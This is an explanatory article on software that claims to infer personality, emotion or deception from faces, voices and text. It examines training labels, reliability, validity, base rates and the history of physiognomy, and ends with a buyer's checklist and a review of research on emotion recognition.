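# Pseudoscience and borderline fraud in AI products that claim to read personality, emotion or intent

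## What these products claim and how they are built

Employers, advertisers and government agencies buy software whose makers say it can detect someone's personality, emotions or intentions. The software takes in a recording of a face or voice, a piece of writing or a signal from the body, and returns a score or category. Vendors tend to sell it as "emotion AI" or "affective computing". Researchers who predict personality traits call their field "personality computing".

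Vendors say their products measure an inner quality, such as anger, conscientiousness or intent to deceive, which is called the *construct*. Cameras and microphones record only *cues*, outward signals such as a scowl, a rise in pitch, a choice of word or the width of a pupil. The vendor must infer the construct from these cues, and most of the dispute about these products concerns that inference.

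### Three families of claim

Personality products score lasting traits, usually psychology's standard *Big Five*: openness to experience, conscientiousness (roughly, being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability, which many papers score in reverse as neuroticism. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* described a product from the Munich company Retorio. Job candidates record 60-second answers to two or three questions, software analyses their faces, voices and words, and recruiters get a Big Five profile of each candidate and a list ranked by fit with the job. One buyer was Airtame, a maker of screen-sharing devices, whose head of people operations thought too many hiring decisions depended on whom the interviewer liked. The technique is now free to anyone with a computer. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) released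 an open toolkit that produces five trait scores from a 15-second clip of a face.

Emotion products claim to read a passing state. MorphCast scores faces during meetings. When the Atlantic writer Ellen Cushing ran it on herself while talking to her boss, it mostly labelled her "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient", according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Advertisers and event organisers buy versions that read crowds. Zenus, a Texas company, told Hilton Hotels that a puppies-and-ice-cream event had engaged guests more than the open bar. Call centres are another market. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) read 86 US patent applications for reading the emotions of workers or job candidates, and found that applicants named customer service more often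 than any other industry.

Other products claim to detect intent and deception, such as who is lying or planning harm. Border and security agencies are the obvious customers, and Scientific American reported that systems for spotting threats at border checkpoints were in use or on trial. Of Boyd and Andalibi's 86 applications, three claimed to estimate threat and two to detect lies. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) makes a similar claim about ordinary offices, stating in its summary line that AI "can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat".

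With intent, a great deal depends on the *base rate*, the share of people in the tested group who really have the trait or intention. Many job applicants are conscientious, wherever one draws the line, but almost no airline passengers carry a bomb. Even if a tool for detecting bombers rarely errs, most of the passengers it flags will be innocent.

Some workplace monitoring doesn't claim to read personality, emotion or intent. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Anyone can check this count of words against the recording. It would become a psychological claim if a manager called it "friendliness".

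### One interview, step by step

Suppose an applicant for a logistics office job records a one-minute answer about how she handles deadlines. The applicant, employer and product are invented, but the components are ordinary.

At 25 frames a second, the video of her answer contains 1,500 still images and a soundtrack. The software finds her face in each frame and marks fixed points on it. Wu and colleagues' toolkit uses either 68 points or a mesh of 468. The software then rotates and scales the face to a standard position and estimates which facial muscles are active, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 5. The movement categories come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial movements by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. One program also tracks the pitch of her voice, and another transcribes her speech.

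The result is a table of numbers: lip corners raised at strength 2 for eleven seconds, average pitch 205 hertz, 148 words, nine of them "um". A patient person with the recording could check every entry. Nothing psychological has happened yet. (Many newer systems skip the named movements and feed the images straight into a neural network. The cues are then patterns that no human can put into words, and the patient person is out of luck.)

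Before the product went on sale, its developers trained the model on thousands of recordings, each with a *label*, the answer that the model should give. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) describes the standard procedure. The model produces an output for each training example, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the gap between output and label and adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink it. The result is a very complicated formula from cues to labels. For the applicant, the formula gives 0.72 for conscientiousness, which the product displays as 72.

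Many systems score each frame or short segment of a clip and average the scores. In training, they give each frame the label of the whole clip. Liao, Song and Gunes (2022) point out in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* that people with different personalities can behave identically for a second or two, so the model trains on near-identical behaviour with contradictory labels.

Finally, the recruiter opens a ranking. The software has compared each candidate's five scores with a target profile for the job, and the applicant is eleventh out of 180. A rival who scored 75 for conscientiousness, three points higher, but matched her on everything else is eighth. The recruiter has time to watch only ten videos. The three-point difference may mean nothing if the applicant's score would change that much when she recorded the same answer on another day. The ranking does not show how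 much it would change.

### Where the labels come from

What the 72 refers to depends on who or what supplied the labels.

The cheapest source is strangers' impressions. Most research on reading personality from video uses a public dataset called First Impressions, which *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) describes: 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds, cut from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Paid crowd workers who had never met the speakers compared clips in pairs. For conscientiousness, according to *Explaining First Impressions* (2018), they judged which speaker seemed more "organized". A statistical model then turned the choices into scores. It gives each clip a strength *s* and assumes that raters pick clip *i* over clip *j* with probability

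exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*sᵢ*) + exp(*sⱼ*)),

so that a clip one unit stronger than another wins about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain the actual choices, and the researchers put the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the invented vendor trained on these clips, the applicant's 72 predicts how organised she would look to strangers in a short video. This is a *perceived trait*, meaning what observers think of a person rather than what the person is like. It might be useful to an advertiser casting a spokesperson, but an employer who needs the invoices done on time needs to know how organised she actually is. The dataset also labels clips rather than people, so the same speaker can have different "true" scores in different videos. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) adds that more than 80% of the validation and test clips share a source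 video with clips in the training set, so a model can do well partly by matching a face or a living room that appeared in training.

The crowd workers also judged whether each speaker deserved a job interview. Their trait ratings accounted for 91% of the variation in those judgments. The raters may have formed one overall impression of each speaker and expressed it in all six ratings. That is at least as plausible as the conclusion a vendor could draw from the figure, that the traits matter for hiring.

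Accuracy figures need the same caution, because they measure agreement with the label. As Boyd and Andalibi note of emotion recognition, a model with zero error would have learned its imperfect training data perfectly. The formula can flatter as well. Liao and colleagues give the usual definition in this field, one minus the average gap between prediction and label. Suppose raters place everyone between 0.4 and 0.6. A program that printed 0.5 for every applicant would then be at least "90% accurate" without looking at anybody. (Liao and colleagues also use a correlation measure, on which such a program would score zero.)

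Some emotion datasets use posed expressions. A researcher asks an actor to look angry, then labels the image "angry". A model trained on these images learns how actors perform anger. That doesn't show it can recognize the feeling, because the actors didn't have to be angry, and psychologists dispute how often angry people make that face. Candid photographs avoid the acting, but somebody has to guess what the person felt. In a 1964 photograph printed in Scientific American, a woman looks distraught, but the uncropped version shows her in a crowd of ecstatic Beatles fans.

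Self-report questionnaires measure the trait more directly. The person in the video answers standard questions about her own habits, and her answers become the label. Some text datasets use Twitter or Reddit users who have posted their own personality data. Self-report labels can represent how someone sees and describes herself, but they are a weaker measure of how she behaves, particularly if she filled in the form while hoping to get a job.

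Self-reported personality is also harder to predict. Liao and colleagues tested fifteen models on both tasks and found that they inferred observers' impressions more reliably than self-reports. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the self-report recordings showing pairs of people interacting. But Wu and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, offer both kinds of score in their 2026 toolkit and restrict the "real personality" score to research because it does not yet perform well enough for real-world use.

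The last option is to wait and record what people do, such as whether the new hire stayed a year or whether officers found drugs in the suitcase. Such a record measures little beyond that outcome. A model trained on sales figures predicts sales, even if the vendor labels its output "conscientiousness". Records of behaviour are also often somebody's opinion. In one patent application that Boyd and Andalibi read, the system's owner, probably the worker's manager, marks past interactions as "a problem" or not, and the model trains on those marks. Good records of lies are scarcer still, so researchers mostly have to use staged lies, told by volunteers on instruction.

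Buyers often cannot find out what kind of labels a product was trained on. Retorio's co-founder told Scientific American that the company trained on interview videos, compiled using paid volunteers and labelled with personality traits. That description could refer to either strangers' ratings or self-reports. In Boyd and Andalibi's sample, 41 of the 86 applications did not describe their training data, and another 17 mentioned it only in general terms.

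### Older attempts

*Physiognomy*, the discredited practice of reading character from facial or bodily features, goes back at least to Babylonian omens about the face, Sublime writes. In 1796 the German physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed phrenology, which measured bumps on the skull to predict mental traits. In the late nineteenth century the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso taught that criminality is inborn and that "atavistic" features, throwbacks to earlier stages of human evolution, reveal it. Slavers, imperialists and later the eugenicists of the Third Reich all drew on these ideas.

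Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, brought in statistics. In 1877 he began to superimpose photographs of convicts, expecting the average to reveal the criminal face. Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, recounts that the supposed criminal likeness disappeared in the blending, leaving what Galton called the "common humanity in all". Modern software can use any numerical difference that separates the labels, even one that nobody could see in a face, and with enough pixels there is nearly always one. Goldenfein observes that the experiments continue even though no accepted theory of why faces should reveal character has ever emerged. Sublime counts commercial products, including Faception and HireVue, as part of the revival. That charge applies to vendors who claim to find character in a face, but less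 well to researchers who say openly that they are modelling stereotypes.

The polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweat. John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, built an early version in 1921. An examiner compares the subject's reactions to different questions and infers deception from the differences. None of these reactions is itself a sign of lying, and fear can cause the same ones in an honest person.

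### How widely organisations use them

Surveys of employers count broader categories than personality, emotion or intent scoring, so at best they give an upper limit on its use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. One of the 15 uses it asked about was monitoring the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a 2025 summary from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, reports that 55% of firms in the United States monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan. Much of that will be monitoring of content rather than tone, and some of the tools involve no AI. So 55% is an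 upper limit on the share of American firms that use software to read emotion in workers' conversations. The figure does not cover facial analysis or job applicants.

In a 2026 survey by SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, 39% of 1,908 respondents had some AI in their HR functions. That figure would include respondents who only use a chatbot to draft job adverts.

Patent records describe the technology in more detail but contain less information about its use. The 86 applications Boyd and Andalibi studied date from 1998 to 2020. Filings rose markedly towards the end of that period, and IBM filed 16 of them. Large technology companies have kept filing. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists applications from Microsoft to record body language and expressions in meetings, from Amazon to track emotion by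 voice and from Nvidia to infer emotion from audio. In December 2025, Meta filed for a wearable that, according to 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*, would record the wearer's voice and surroundings all day and analyse mood. Most patents never become products, as the Irish Times column notes, and Meta makes the same point about its own patents in eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions*.

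## Tests that separate measurement from pseudoscience

The invented logistics applicant scored 72 for conscientiousness and came eleventh. Psychologists have argued for about a century over when such a number counts as a measurement, and the tests they developed for questionnaires apply to software with little change. These tests assess reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct for a stated use.

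A test has to be validated for a stated use. A typing test can show an employer who types fast, but not who steals. A lot of marketing fails this requirement because the vendor calls a product "scientifically validated" without saying for what use.

### Reliability

To check reliability, a tester has the same people record their answers again a fortnight later and correlates the two sets of scores. (A correlation, written *r*, is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together.) The result also gives the typical error in one person's score:

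typical error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability).

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, which is respectable. The typical error in one applicant's score is then about 4.5 points. The typical error in the difference between two applicants' scores is larger, about 6.3 points, because both scores contain error. Two equally conscientious applicants would score at least three points apart, the gap that separated eighth place from eleventh, over 60% of the time.

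Language models pass an easy version of this test, which is to score the same interview twice. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews and found high reliability. A person might still get a different score from a different conversation. Auditors have found hiring products that fail even the easy version, changing an applicant's personality scores when the same résumé arrived in another file format.

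An unreliable score can't be very valid, because error weakens its correlation with the trait. The correlation between two measures can't normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A score with a reliability of 0.25 therefore can't normally correlate above 0.5 with even a perfect measure of the trait.

A reliable score can still be worthless. Shoe size hardly changes from week to week, so it would be a very reliable score for conscientiousness, but a useless one. Coifman's models did only a little better. Their steady scores correlated at no more than 0.27 with the speakers' own questionnaire answers. The questionnaire had only ten items for five traits, so it probably contributed some of the error. But even if its reliability were only 0.6 and the models' 0.9, correlations as high as 0.73 would still be possible.

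Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way, because many raters can share the same error. People largely agree in their first impressions of faces, but *The Effectiveness of Multi-Label Classification and Multi-Output Regression in Social Trait Recognition*, a paper on training software to reproduce these impressions, warns that they may not match people's actual character.

### Agreement and separation

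Testing whether a score tracks a trait requires another measure of the trait that is independent of the product. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* uses a good design for this. The researchers had ChatGPT infer the Big Five traits of 1,000 Facebook users from each person's latest 200 status updates, then compared the results with the users' scores on a 100-item questionnaire.

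The best example of a clear pass comes from outside personality assessment. In *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment*, people answered questionnaires about psychological distress on paper, on a website and through a chatbot. Chatbot scores on one questionnaire correlated at 0.85 with paper scores on a different one. Coifman's 0.27 fails by that standard. The comparison is a little unfair, because the chatbot only had to ask the questionnaire's questions, whereas Coifman's models had to infer the answers from people talking about their lives. It is still relevant, because vendors charge for that kind of inference.

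Inference also makes a test's contents harder to judge. Anyone can read a questionnaire item such as "I keep my desk tidy" and judge whether it concerns conscientiousness. But *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* notes that machine learning finds such varied cues that researchers struggle to say in advance which ones should go with which trait. A buyer who can't judge the contents has to rely more on the outside evidence.

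A measure should also be distinguishable from measures of other traits. Psychologists usually check this with a grid that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, which shows the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Suppose a video product's scores for conscientiousness and extraversion correlate at 0.75, while its conscientiousness score correlates at only 0.2 with a conscientiousness questionnaire. The software is probably measuring one thing, perhaps how lively somebody looks on camera, and reporting it under two names. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) likewise treats high correlations between supposedly distinct constructs as a sign of contamination.

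The distress questionnaires also passed this test. Their scores did not correlate significantly with a measure of alcohol use after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The crowd ratings in the First Impressions dataset seem to fail it, since they may all express one overall impression. One possible cause is the "attractiveness halo", the tendency to think better of attractive people in general.

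### Prediction, added value and transfer

Engineers call any output of a model a "prediction", including a guess about a photograph taken years ago. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) point out in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that these models rarely predict the future. An employer who hears that a product "predicts performance" should find out whether anyone checked its predictions against how people later performed.

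In a fair trial, the firm scores every applicant, hides the scores from managers, hires as it always has, and a year later compares the scores with how the hires performed. The product passes if high scorers did better. A common substitute is to hire the high scorers and report that, say, 85% of them worked out. This doesn't show that the product works, because the success rate may have been 85% before the firm used it, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, and managers who have seen the scores may judge high scorers less strictly.

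The product also has to improve on cheaper methods. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with job performance and a video score at 0.2. If the two are unrelated to each other, using both raises the share of the variation in performance that the firm can account for from 9% to 13%, which may be worth paying for. If they correlate with each other at 0.6, the share rises only from 9% to 9.1%. The video score on its own predicts performance equally well in both cases, but in the second it adds almost nothing to the questionnaire. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports that a chatbot reduced social desirability bias, the pull towards answers that make one look good, but had lower predictive validity than the psychometric tests. A firm with a serious faking problem might still want the chatbot.

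Finally, results have to transfer to the people and settings the buyer will use the product on. Suppose a vendor trains a model on American sales applicants and tests it on Polish warehouse applicants, none of whom were in the training data. The model passes if the correlation between its scores and job performance barely drops. Testing on clips chosen at random from the original dataset is much easier to pass, especially when the same speakers appear in both the training and test sets. Heart attack diagnosis is a well-known example of failed transfer. Most studies of symptoms observed men, and Andrews and colleagues report that women are 50% more likely to go undiagnosed. A model trained on those diagnoses would reproduce the same errors.

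### What accuracy means for one person

Suppose 10,000 travellers pass a checkpoint and 10 of them are lying about something that matters. A lie detector that is right 80% of the time, for liars and honest people alike, flags 8 of the 10 liars and 20% of the 9,990 honest travellers, which is 1,998 people. Of the 2,006 travellers flagged for further questioning, 0.4% are lying.

Most of the flagged travellers are honest even though the detector has not malfunctioned, because honest travellers are so numerous that the fifth it wrongly flags far outnumber the liars it catches. If half the travellers were lying, the same detector would be right about 80% of those it flagged. At the original base rate, it would have to be right 99.9% of the time on both groups for even half of the flagged travellers to be liars. Its overall accuracy is also lower than that of calling every traveller honest, which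 would classify 9,990 travellers correctly, against 8,000 for the detector.

Trait scores need a different calculation, because traits come in degrees. Suppose score and trait both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, jointly, with correlation *r*. The chance that a person above the median on the score is also above the median on the trait is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, the trait equals *r* times the score plus √(1 − *r*²) times everything else that affects it. If we plot each person as a point, with the score on the horizontal axis and "everything else" on the vertical axis, the cloud of points is round because the two are independent. The share of people in any wedge therefore depends only on its angle. People above the median on the score fill the right-hand half, which spans 180 degrees. Those who are also above the median on the trait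 fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus arcsin(*r*). Dividing that angle by 180 degrees gives the formula.

| Correlation between score and trait | Chance that a high scorer is really above the median |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

When a tool scores someone above the median, Coifman's best correlation corresponds to about a 59% chance that the person really is above it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites one of the better published results, an average correlation of 0.37 from a model built on more than 3 million job interview transcripts, which gives 62%. These figures are averages over everyone scored above the median. The chance is higher for someone with an extremely high score and close to 50% for someone just above the median.

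### Pseudoscience and pseudotechnology

A product that fails some of these tests may just be bad rather than pseudoscientific. The word "pseudoscience" has always been an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* dates its oldest known use in English to 1796, when the historian James Pettit Andrew applied it to alchemy.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates pseudoscience from ordinary bad science by its commitment to a doctrine. In *With all this Pseudoscience, Why so Little Pseudotechnology?*, he says a pseudoscience concerns a subject within the domain of science, is badly unreliable, and includes a doctrine whose followers falsely present it as the best knowledge available. Creationism fits this definition, but a careless experiment doesn't, because it involves no such doctrine.

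Hansson calls a technology *pseudotechnology* only if it is "irreparably dysfunctional for its intended purpose", because its principles of construction cannot be made to work. A bicycle with two flat tyres and a broken chain doesn't qualify, because it can be repaired. Hansson thinks people seldom speak of pseudotechnology because users usually notice when a device doesn't work. That is true of bicycles, but products that claim to read personality, emotion or intent can fail for years without anyone noticing. A border officer who waves a liar through will probably never hear about it, and an employer doesn't see the careers of the people it turned down.

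The high bar also makes the charge almost impossible to prove, because a critic would have to show that no future version of a face-reading product could work. In *Facial Analysis AI as Social Pseudotechnology*, Seppälä and Hirvonen (2026) propose a definition based on evidence instead. A device is a pseudotechnology if there is no justification for believing that it can achieve its practical purpose better than chance through its principles of operation. A device that does achieve its purpose is also a pseudotechnology if there is no justification for believing that it does so through the features its makers call crucial.

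A deception detector with no evidence that it does better than chance falls under the first part. The second part covers products that get results without measuring what they claim to measure. Suppose a border agency installs a machine that supposedly reads lies from the eyes, and smuggling falls. If smugglers stayed away because they believed in the machine, a fake one would have worked as well. Or suppose a hiring tool claims to read conscientiousness from facial movement and does pick good workers, but only because it responds to tidy backgrounds. The description of the tool is false even though the employer is satisfied with it.

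Seppälä and Hirvonen conclude that problematic facial analysis is a form of "social pseudotechnology", although it might not be pseudoscience. Hansson's criteria help explain the distinction. Pseudoscience requires a doctrine about the world, while pseudotechnology requires only a device and an unjustified claim about what it does. A firm can sell a conscientiousness score without holding any theory of faces, using statistical methods that are respectable elsewhere. If the firm claims in its brochure that character shows in the jaw, it has a doctrine, and both labels may fit.

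An untested laboratory prototype would seem to meet the first part of the definition, but calling it a pseudotechnology is harsh. The definition works better for products already on sale, whose makers have had the chance to collect evidence.

Vendors and consultants often respond to criticism by saying that customers find the product useful. *Pseudoscience and the Claim of Practical Utility* (Luoma and Hirvonen, 2026) examines this defence using DISC, the personality classification behind Thomas Erikson's bestseller *Surrounded by Idiots*. It describes six social mechanisms that could make such a system appear to work even if its theory were false. As a hypothetical example, a team that spends an afternoon discussing how its members like to work may get on better afterwards, whatever types the consultant assigned.

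### How machine learning lends old ideas credit

Andrews and colleagues explain why physiognomy has come back through computer science in particular. Researchers train a model to sort faces by a label, such as a personality trait or a criminal conviction. When the model accurately sorts faces it hasn't seen, they treat this as evidence that the trait shows in the face, and they often propose a biological cause.

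Andrews and colleagues accept that the models are accurate and that their accuracy reflects a real pattern. But nearly all data contain patterns, and some come from the way people collected, photographed or labelled the examples rather than from the world. Researchers can't tell from a high score which kind a model has found. To show that it reads character, they would have to rule out other explanations, such as grooming, age or the angle of the head. None of the studies that Andrews and colleagues examine establishes that it measures what it claims to measure. In the second century, the physician Galen made much the same complaint about physiognomists, who reported which features went with which traits without stating the cause.

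Luck can also explain a positive result. According to an article from McGill University, anyone who tests 18 personality factors on small enough sets of photographs will beat chance on a couple of them. If each of 18 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is about 60%.

Using a machine then makes the result look impartial. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who claimed to detect criminality from ID photographs, called their method "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers". But courts and police decided who counted as a criminal, so the labels already contained such judgments. Andrews and colleagues call this "laundering". They find the same appeal to neutral data in Galton, who wanted facts gathered "without any theory or general principle" that might prejudice how they were seen.

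In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) examines this idea of "theory-free" inference. To generalise from examples, a learner has to assume something about how the next case resembles the previous ones. The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical version of this point. They show that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible worlds, each counted equally, so a method does well only because its assumptions suit the world in which it is used.

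Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers relied on theory as well as data, although people often take its success as a triumph of data over theory. They gave it evolutionary comparisons between related proteins, built its architecture around the geometry of the problem, and penalised it in training for chemically implausible bonds. The counterexample is a popular way of plotting gene activity that reduces thousands of dimensions to two, supposedly without imposing theory on the data. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021 on a simple shape they already knew. They couldn't recover the shape from the plot, and the plot contained groupings that weren't in the original.

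Interview software also rests on theory, though nobody may have written it down. Somebody decided that five numbers describe a person, that a minute of video is enough to estimate them, and that strangers' ratings or questionnaires give the correct values. Calling the result data-driven only makes those decisions harder to question.

Stark and Hutson (2022) define the problem more broadly in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*. They coin "physiognomic AI" for software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities, protected status (such as race or gender) or future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics. These include voice, gait and heart rate as well as faces. The definition is deliberately broad because narrow ones let companies escape regulation by renaming a product. Stark and Hutson want to abolish all software that fits it.

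The concept of physiognomic AI helps identify similarities between technologies, but it doesn't separate measurement from pseudoscience. It seems to cover even a running watch that estimates fitness from heart rate. Stark and Hutson write that "Any computer system that uses AI technologies is, by this definition, physiognomic AI", which they can't mean literally. They accept the criticism that they group benign technologies with harmful ones, but answer that many common technologies rest on physiognomic principles and that all of them could discriminate, so all need scrutiny. That is a reasonable argument about regulation. Their claim that these technologies predict no better than random number generators is weaker. Andrews and colleagues don't need that claim, and a correlation of 0.37 is enough to refute it as a general statement.

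### The case for prediction without a theory

To act on a correlation, one only needs it to hold next time. Someone who takes an umbrella because the barometer has fallen needn't know why it fell, or believe that barometers cause rain. This is a problem for Andrews and colleagues, who hold that acting on a model's output means interpreting it causally. Srećković, Berber and Filipović, philosophers whom Andrews criticises, describe machine learning as a forward-looking tool that predicts without assuming any mechanism. Even Sublime, who thinks the field has forgotten the difference between correlation and cause, grants that a diagnostic model sometimes has an advantage because it weighs signs a doctor wouldn't have considered.

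Weather forecasting is probably the best example. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records without being given the equations of the atmosphere, and beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures. Andrews could fairly reply that physics-based models helped produce those records, but forecasters can use GraphCast without settling that argument.

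Weak correlations can be valuable too. If a large employer hires the top tenth of applicants on a score that correlates at only 0.2 with the trait it wants, its recruits will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the applicant pool on that trait, roughly the 64th percentile. Over thousands of hires, that difference is worth a substantial amount of money. Even the lie detector at the checkpoint does better than random selection. It catches 8 liars among the 2,006 travellers it flags, while officers who picked 2,006 travellers at random would expect to find 2.

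So the defence works for some products, and it works best when the label is the outcome the buyer cares about, the results come back quickly, and mistakes do little harm. An advertiser choosing between two versions of an advert is in that position. A wrong prediction means only that somebody sees a less appealing advert, and the advertiser can check the predictions against sales within days. The vendor can say that people with this score buy more, without claiming anything about personality.

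Most of the disputed products are harder to defend, because their vendors call the score a mere prediction but label it with a trait such as "conscientiousness" on the dashboard. With that label, the vendor is telling the recruiter that the number describes the applicant. This claim requires evidence that the score measures the trait, which the prediction defence was meant to make unnecessary.

The correlation also has to hold once the product is in use. Applicants who hear that smiling raises their score will smile. Confounds also shift, so a model that learned to recognise the better-lit office will become less accurate when everyone interviews from home. And if the labels record past decisions, the model can be highly accurate and still repeat an injustice. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a bank that has long refused loans to Black applicants, and whose algorithm learns to keep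 refusing them.

Who bears the errors also matters. An employer with thousands of recruits gets the average benefit. But at a correlation of 0.2, 44% of the applicants who score in the bottom half belong in the top half on the trait, and each of them loses a job. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, since human interviewers make mistakes too. At the checkpoint, asking 1,998 innocent people one extra polite question might be tolerable, but detaining them would not be.

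### A buyer's checklist

Glover, in *Machine learning without critical thinking only encourages tech pseudoscience*, puts four questions to a study that claimed to detect autism from faces. Had the researchers shown a link, proposed a mechanism, described how they chose and labelled their data, and given enough detail for someone else to repeat the work? The answer was no each time. A buyer can sometimes do without the mechanism, but needs the other three. These questions would cover most purchases:

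1. What does the score claim to measure, for what decision, and who or what supplied the training labels?
2. If the same person does the test again next week, by how many points does the score usually change?
3. How strongly does the score correlate with an independent measure of the trait, and with traits it is supposed to leave out?
4. Did anyone compare scores with later outcomes, including outcomes for people with low scores?
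5. How much does the score add to a questionnaire or an ordinary interview?
6. What were the results for people like ours, in a setting like ours, group by group?
7. At our base rate, how many of every 100 people flagged will be innocent?
8. May we, or an outsider of our choosing, repeat the test and publish the result?

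## Experiments on reading emotion from faces and voices

Software can read anger from a scowl only if angry people usually scowl and other people usually don't. Psychologists tested such links long before anyone sold software based on them, and still disagree about the results.

### Basic emotions and posed photographs

Products that label a face "angry" or "sad" usually draw on basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman, co-author of the Facial Action Coding System, developed from the 1960s. According to the theory, a few emotions (usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) evolved with their own facial expressions, which people everywhere make and recognise. An angry person, for example, lowers the brows, widens the eyes and tightens the lips. The theory allows for variation, since people hide or exaggerate their feelings or follow local manners. But each emotion is supposed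 to have a typical face, distinctive enough for an observer to infer the feeling from it.

Ekman chose his six emotions partly for convenience. He told *Nature*, in an article that *Scientific American* reprinted as *Expression of Doubt*, that shame and guilt have no obvious outward sign.

In the usual experiment, a researcher shows participants a photograph of somebody posing one of these faces and asks them to pick the matching emotion from a short list of words. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of 87 experiments on recognising emotion, most of this type, with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Participants chose the expected word far more often than they would by chance, especially when the person in the photograph came from their own culture.

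Ekman's claim that expressions are universal relied heavily on his work with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. In one study, he read them short stories and asked each person to show the face they would make in that situation. Thirty-four American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose among six emotion words. They picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would have given 17%. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, still reports that the Americans recognised these faces "with high accuracy", which overstates the result for surprise and is wrong for fear.

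The short list of words also inflates agreement. A viewer who takes a scowl for concentration can't say so if the list contains only six emotions. Suppose another viewer can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. "Happiness" is the only clearly pleasant word on the list, so she labels every smile correctly. For a scowl she guesses among the four unpleasant words and is right 25% of the time, instead of the 17% expected from guessing among all six. Some experiments tell participants a story about an insult and offer two photographs, one of a scowl and one of a smile. The same viewer would choose correctly every time without knowing anything about anger. Participants also favour words they haven't used yet, and they can learn the intended pairs as faces and words repeat. In 1993 the psychologist James Russell got people to agree that a frown showed fear, by controlling which words they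 could choose.

When people describe faces in their own words, agreement drops to moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones. It drops further in small, remote societies. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal recognition in two studies of the Hadza of northern Tanzania. In their own words, Hadza participants called a smiling face happy 44% of the time and a scowling face angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed gasp, which Ekman classed as an expression of fear, as a threat to attack.

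Participants in such places sometimes describe an action, such as "looking", instead of a feeling. Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman on the early studies, wrote that when people answered this way, the researchers asked them for an emotion word.

Most of the people in the photographs weren't feeling the emotion they posed, so these experiments can't show that viewers were right about anyone's feelings.

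### The 2019 review

Barrett and colleagues wrote their review for the editors of *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, who wanted a panel whose members disagreed with one another. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is a leading critic of basic emotion theory. Ralph Adolphs studies the brain, Stacy Marsella builds virtual humans, Aleix Martinez works on computer vision and Seth Pollak studies children. The review also criticises experiments with posed faces that Adolphs and Pollak had published. The panel spent two and a half years reviewing about 1,000 papers, according to Scientific American. The papers covered adults in industrial and remote societies, infants, children and people born blind.

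The panel first looked at how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion. They call this "reliability", but "hit rate" is clearer because it is not the reliability of a test score. They then looked at specificity, which is high if people rarely make the face without having the emotion. Both results have to generalise across studies, settings and cultures. For the inference to be valid, the person must also have really been in the emotional state. Studies almost never establish this independently, because no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity dependably identifies anger or any other emotion. Researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel.

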